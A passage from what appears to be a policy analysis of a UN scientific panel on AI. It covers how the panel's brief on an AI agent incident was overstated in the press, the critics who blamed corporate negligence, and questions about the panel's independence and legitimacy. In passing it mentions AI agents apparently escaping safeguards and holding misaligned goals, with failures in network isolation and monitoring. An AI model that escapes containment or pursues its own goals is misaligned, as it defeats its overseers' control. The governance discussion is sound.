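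| UN News, as republished by Global Issues | The Panel "calls for stronger safeguards" | The headline writer's |
| Hindustan Times | The UN "has called for a comprehensive review of the technology" | The newspaper's |

The brief's sentence about combining safeguards is already mild advice. It doesn't state the aim, presumably to keep agents from escaping, but hardly anyone rejects that aim, and OpenAI surely doesn't. The advice also follows from the evidence, because several protections had failed at once. The Panel did not say who should combine which safeguards, or at what cost.

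Lu, an Australian specialist in AI safety, made a prescription in the press release when she said "We need to adapt existing safeguards", even though "we" could mean engineers, companies or governments. Her description of options from other industries, which she said "may not be enough", would by itself have informed governments without advising them. The IPCC's communications strategy would have required her to make clear that she was speaking for herself, but the press release identified her as a member of the Panel and did not say that the opinion was hers alone.

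UN News then turned one member's opinion into the Panel's. Its article said the scientific body had "called on Monday for AI safeguards to be adapted", and its headline referred to "stronger" safeguards. The wire service dpa-AFX copied most of this in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The UN's own news service wrote the original headline, so the Panel can't blame hostile or careless outsiders for it, and readers have little reason to know that the service doesn't speak for the Panel.

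The Panel had suggested that keeping AI safe "may be becoming" a problem for countries to handle together and not only for companies. Hindustan Times removed the remaining caution, writing that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely as a corporate governance issue". It also attributed a call for a review to the UN as a whole, although the Panel does not speak for the UN.

None of this is likely to have harmed the Panel's standing with the public. In Kotcher's experiment, a scientist lost no credibility by urging people to act without saying how, and Lu was no more specific. The greater risk is with governments such as the United States, which had said the UN would use the Panel to regulate AI and could now quote a UN headline in support.

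The haste is also a concern. The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and the press release repeats Lu's sentence about adapting safeguards within one quotation. Hindustan Times copied the repetition. This mistake is harmless, but it shows how an error can pass unnoticed from an official document into a newspaper, much as the date 2035 passed from one report to the next.

### Disagreement over the diagnosis

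In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object more to the brief itself than to its publicity. They ask why the Panel chose this incident first, and argue that it treated a failure of corporate oversight mainly as a fault in the AI. They say it gave too much attention to abstract risks of losing control and too little to corporate liability, a long-established remedy.

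This criticism is partly unfair. The Panel did call overlooked cybersecurity practices the "immediate lesson", and it listed failures in isolating the network, handling credentials, monitoring and response. It also had good reason to choose this case, because few AI incidents come with disclosures from two companies and an outside investigation.

But the Panel called the agents' goals the "more insidious and grave concern", and that ranking matters for policy. The natural response to a problem with how AI systems learn is research into training and monitoring, while the natural response to negligence is to make the company pay. The facts of the incident fit both accounts, since a company can be careless with a system that also has bad goals. A government that read only the Panel's account would be more likely to consider engineering than legal action, although nobody had recommended either.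 Neither the web page nor the press release includes liability among the approaches from other industries, even though airlines and nuclear operators are liable for their accidents.

Yann LeCun also sees such incidents as engineering failures rather than an existential threat. He probably disagrees with Tucker and colleagues about how strictly to regulate AI companies, but their objections to the Panel's emphasis are similar.

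### Independence and legitimacy

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In the think tank's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that a scientific panel needs both credibility and political legitimacy. Too much government involvement damages its credibility, and too little makes governments ignore its findings. The IPCC manages this with layers of rules about who decides what. Oweke thinks the UN panel has no equivalent, because governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution instead.

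Developing countries had wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts, but richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. Berlin showed the risk of giving governments a veto, but a country with no AI industry and few AI scientists has few ways besides political influence to make sure that experts take its problems seriously. The Panel partly meets this concern by including members from Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

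Both sides agreed that the Panel should be independent of the big technology companies, but by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main jobs at American technology firms. Excluding them would have left out people who know how companies build the most advanced models, and four people can't outvote 36. They could still influence a chapter that few other members understand, so readers should know which members wrote each part.

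Governments also wanted to keep the UN at a distance, because its agencies compete for money and responsibility for AI. According to Oweke, they did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat and chose to draw on a wider group of agencies. In practice, that office and its head, Gill, coordinate the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. The Panel insists that Gill and the office do not direct its scientific work, and nothing suggests that they do. But the office is the media contact for the Panel's press releases, and the clearest overstatements of the Panel's findings came from UN officials and the UN's news service.

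At the vote in February, Britain's delegate urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish the rules. In October, Tucker and colleagues still listed the Panel's "structural opacity" among their complaints. Publishing rules would be the easiest improvement, and they could also cover who speaks for the Panel and how.

### Its standing in late 2026

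The Panel's influence has grown quickly. dpa-AFX reported that Guterres strongly backed the brief on the day it came out and invited AI companies and safety institutes to contribute. He also welcomed a declaration by 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, that AI must remain under human control, and noted that the declaration called for exploring an international institution that could set standards and verify that countries meet them. As a political leader he was free to do this, but he presented the Panel's evidence and a particular policy to the same audience on the same day.

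Bengio himself went further than the Panel. In October he and Geoffrey Hinton were among 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter calling for an international body to oversee advanced AI, according to a Russian news report, *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). The letter, which cited the Hugging Face incident, also asked companies to cut AI models off from outside networks during tests, and called for independent supervision of those tests and a register of serious security incidents. The demands for independent scrutiny and incident reporting closely resemble approaches that his Panel had presented as options the month before. He is entitled to his opinion, but a government that opposes such a body will find it harder to believe that the Panel was not recommending those options.

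Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology at the European Commission, replied that the EU's AI Act already gave enough protection. A government that supports the Panel can therefore accept its evidence and still reject its co-chair's preferred policy, as the division of labour is meant to allow.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still has to produce a full annual report. It plans to present its next report at the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to its *Preliminary Report* page. Guterres, its most prominent supporter, leaves office at the end of 2026, and governments can reconsider the mandate from September 2027. By then the Panel will have published perhaps one full report, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, will probably still oppose it.
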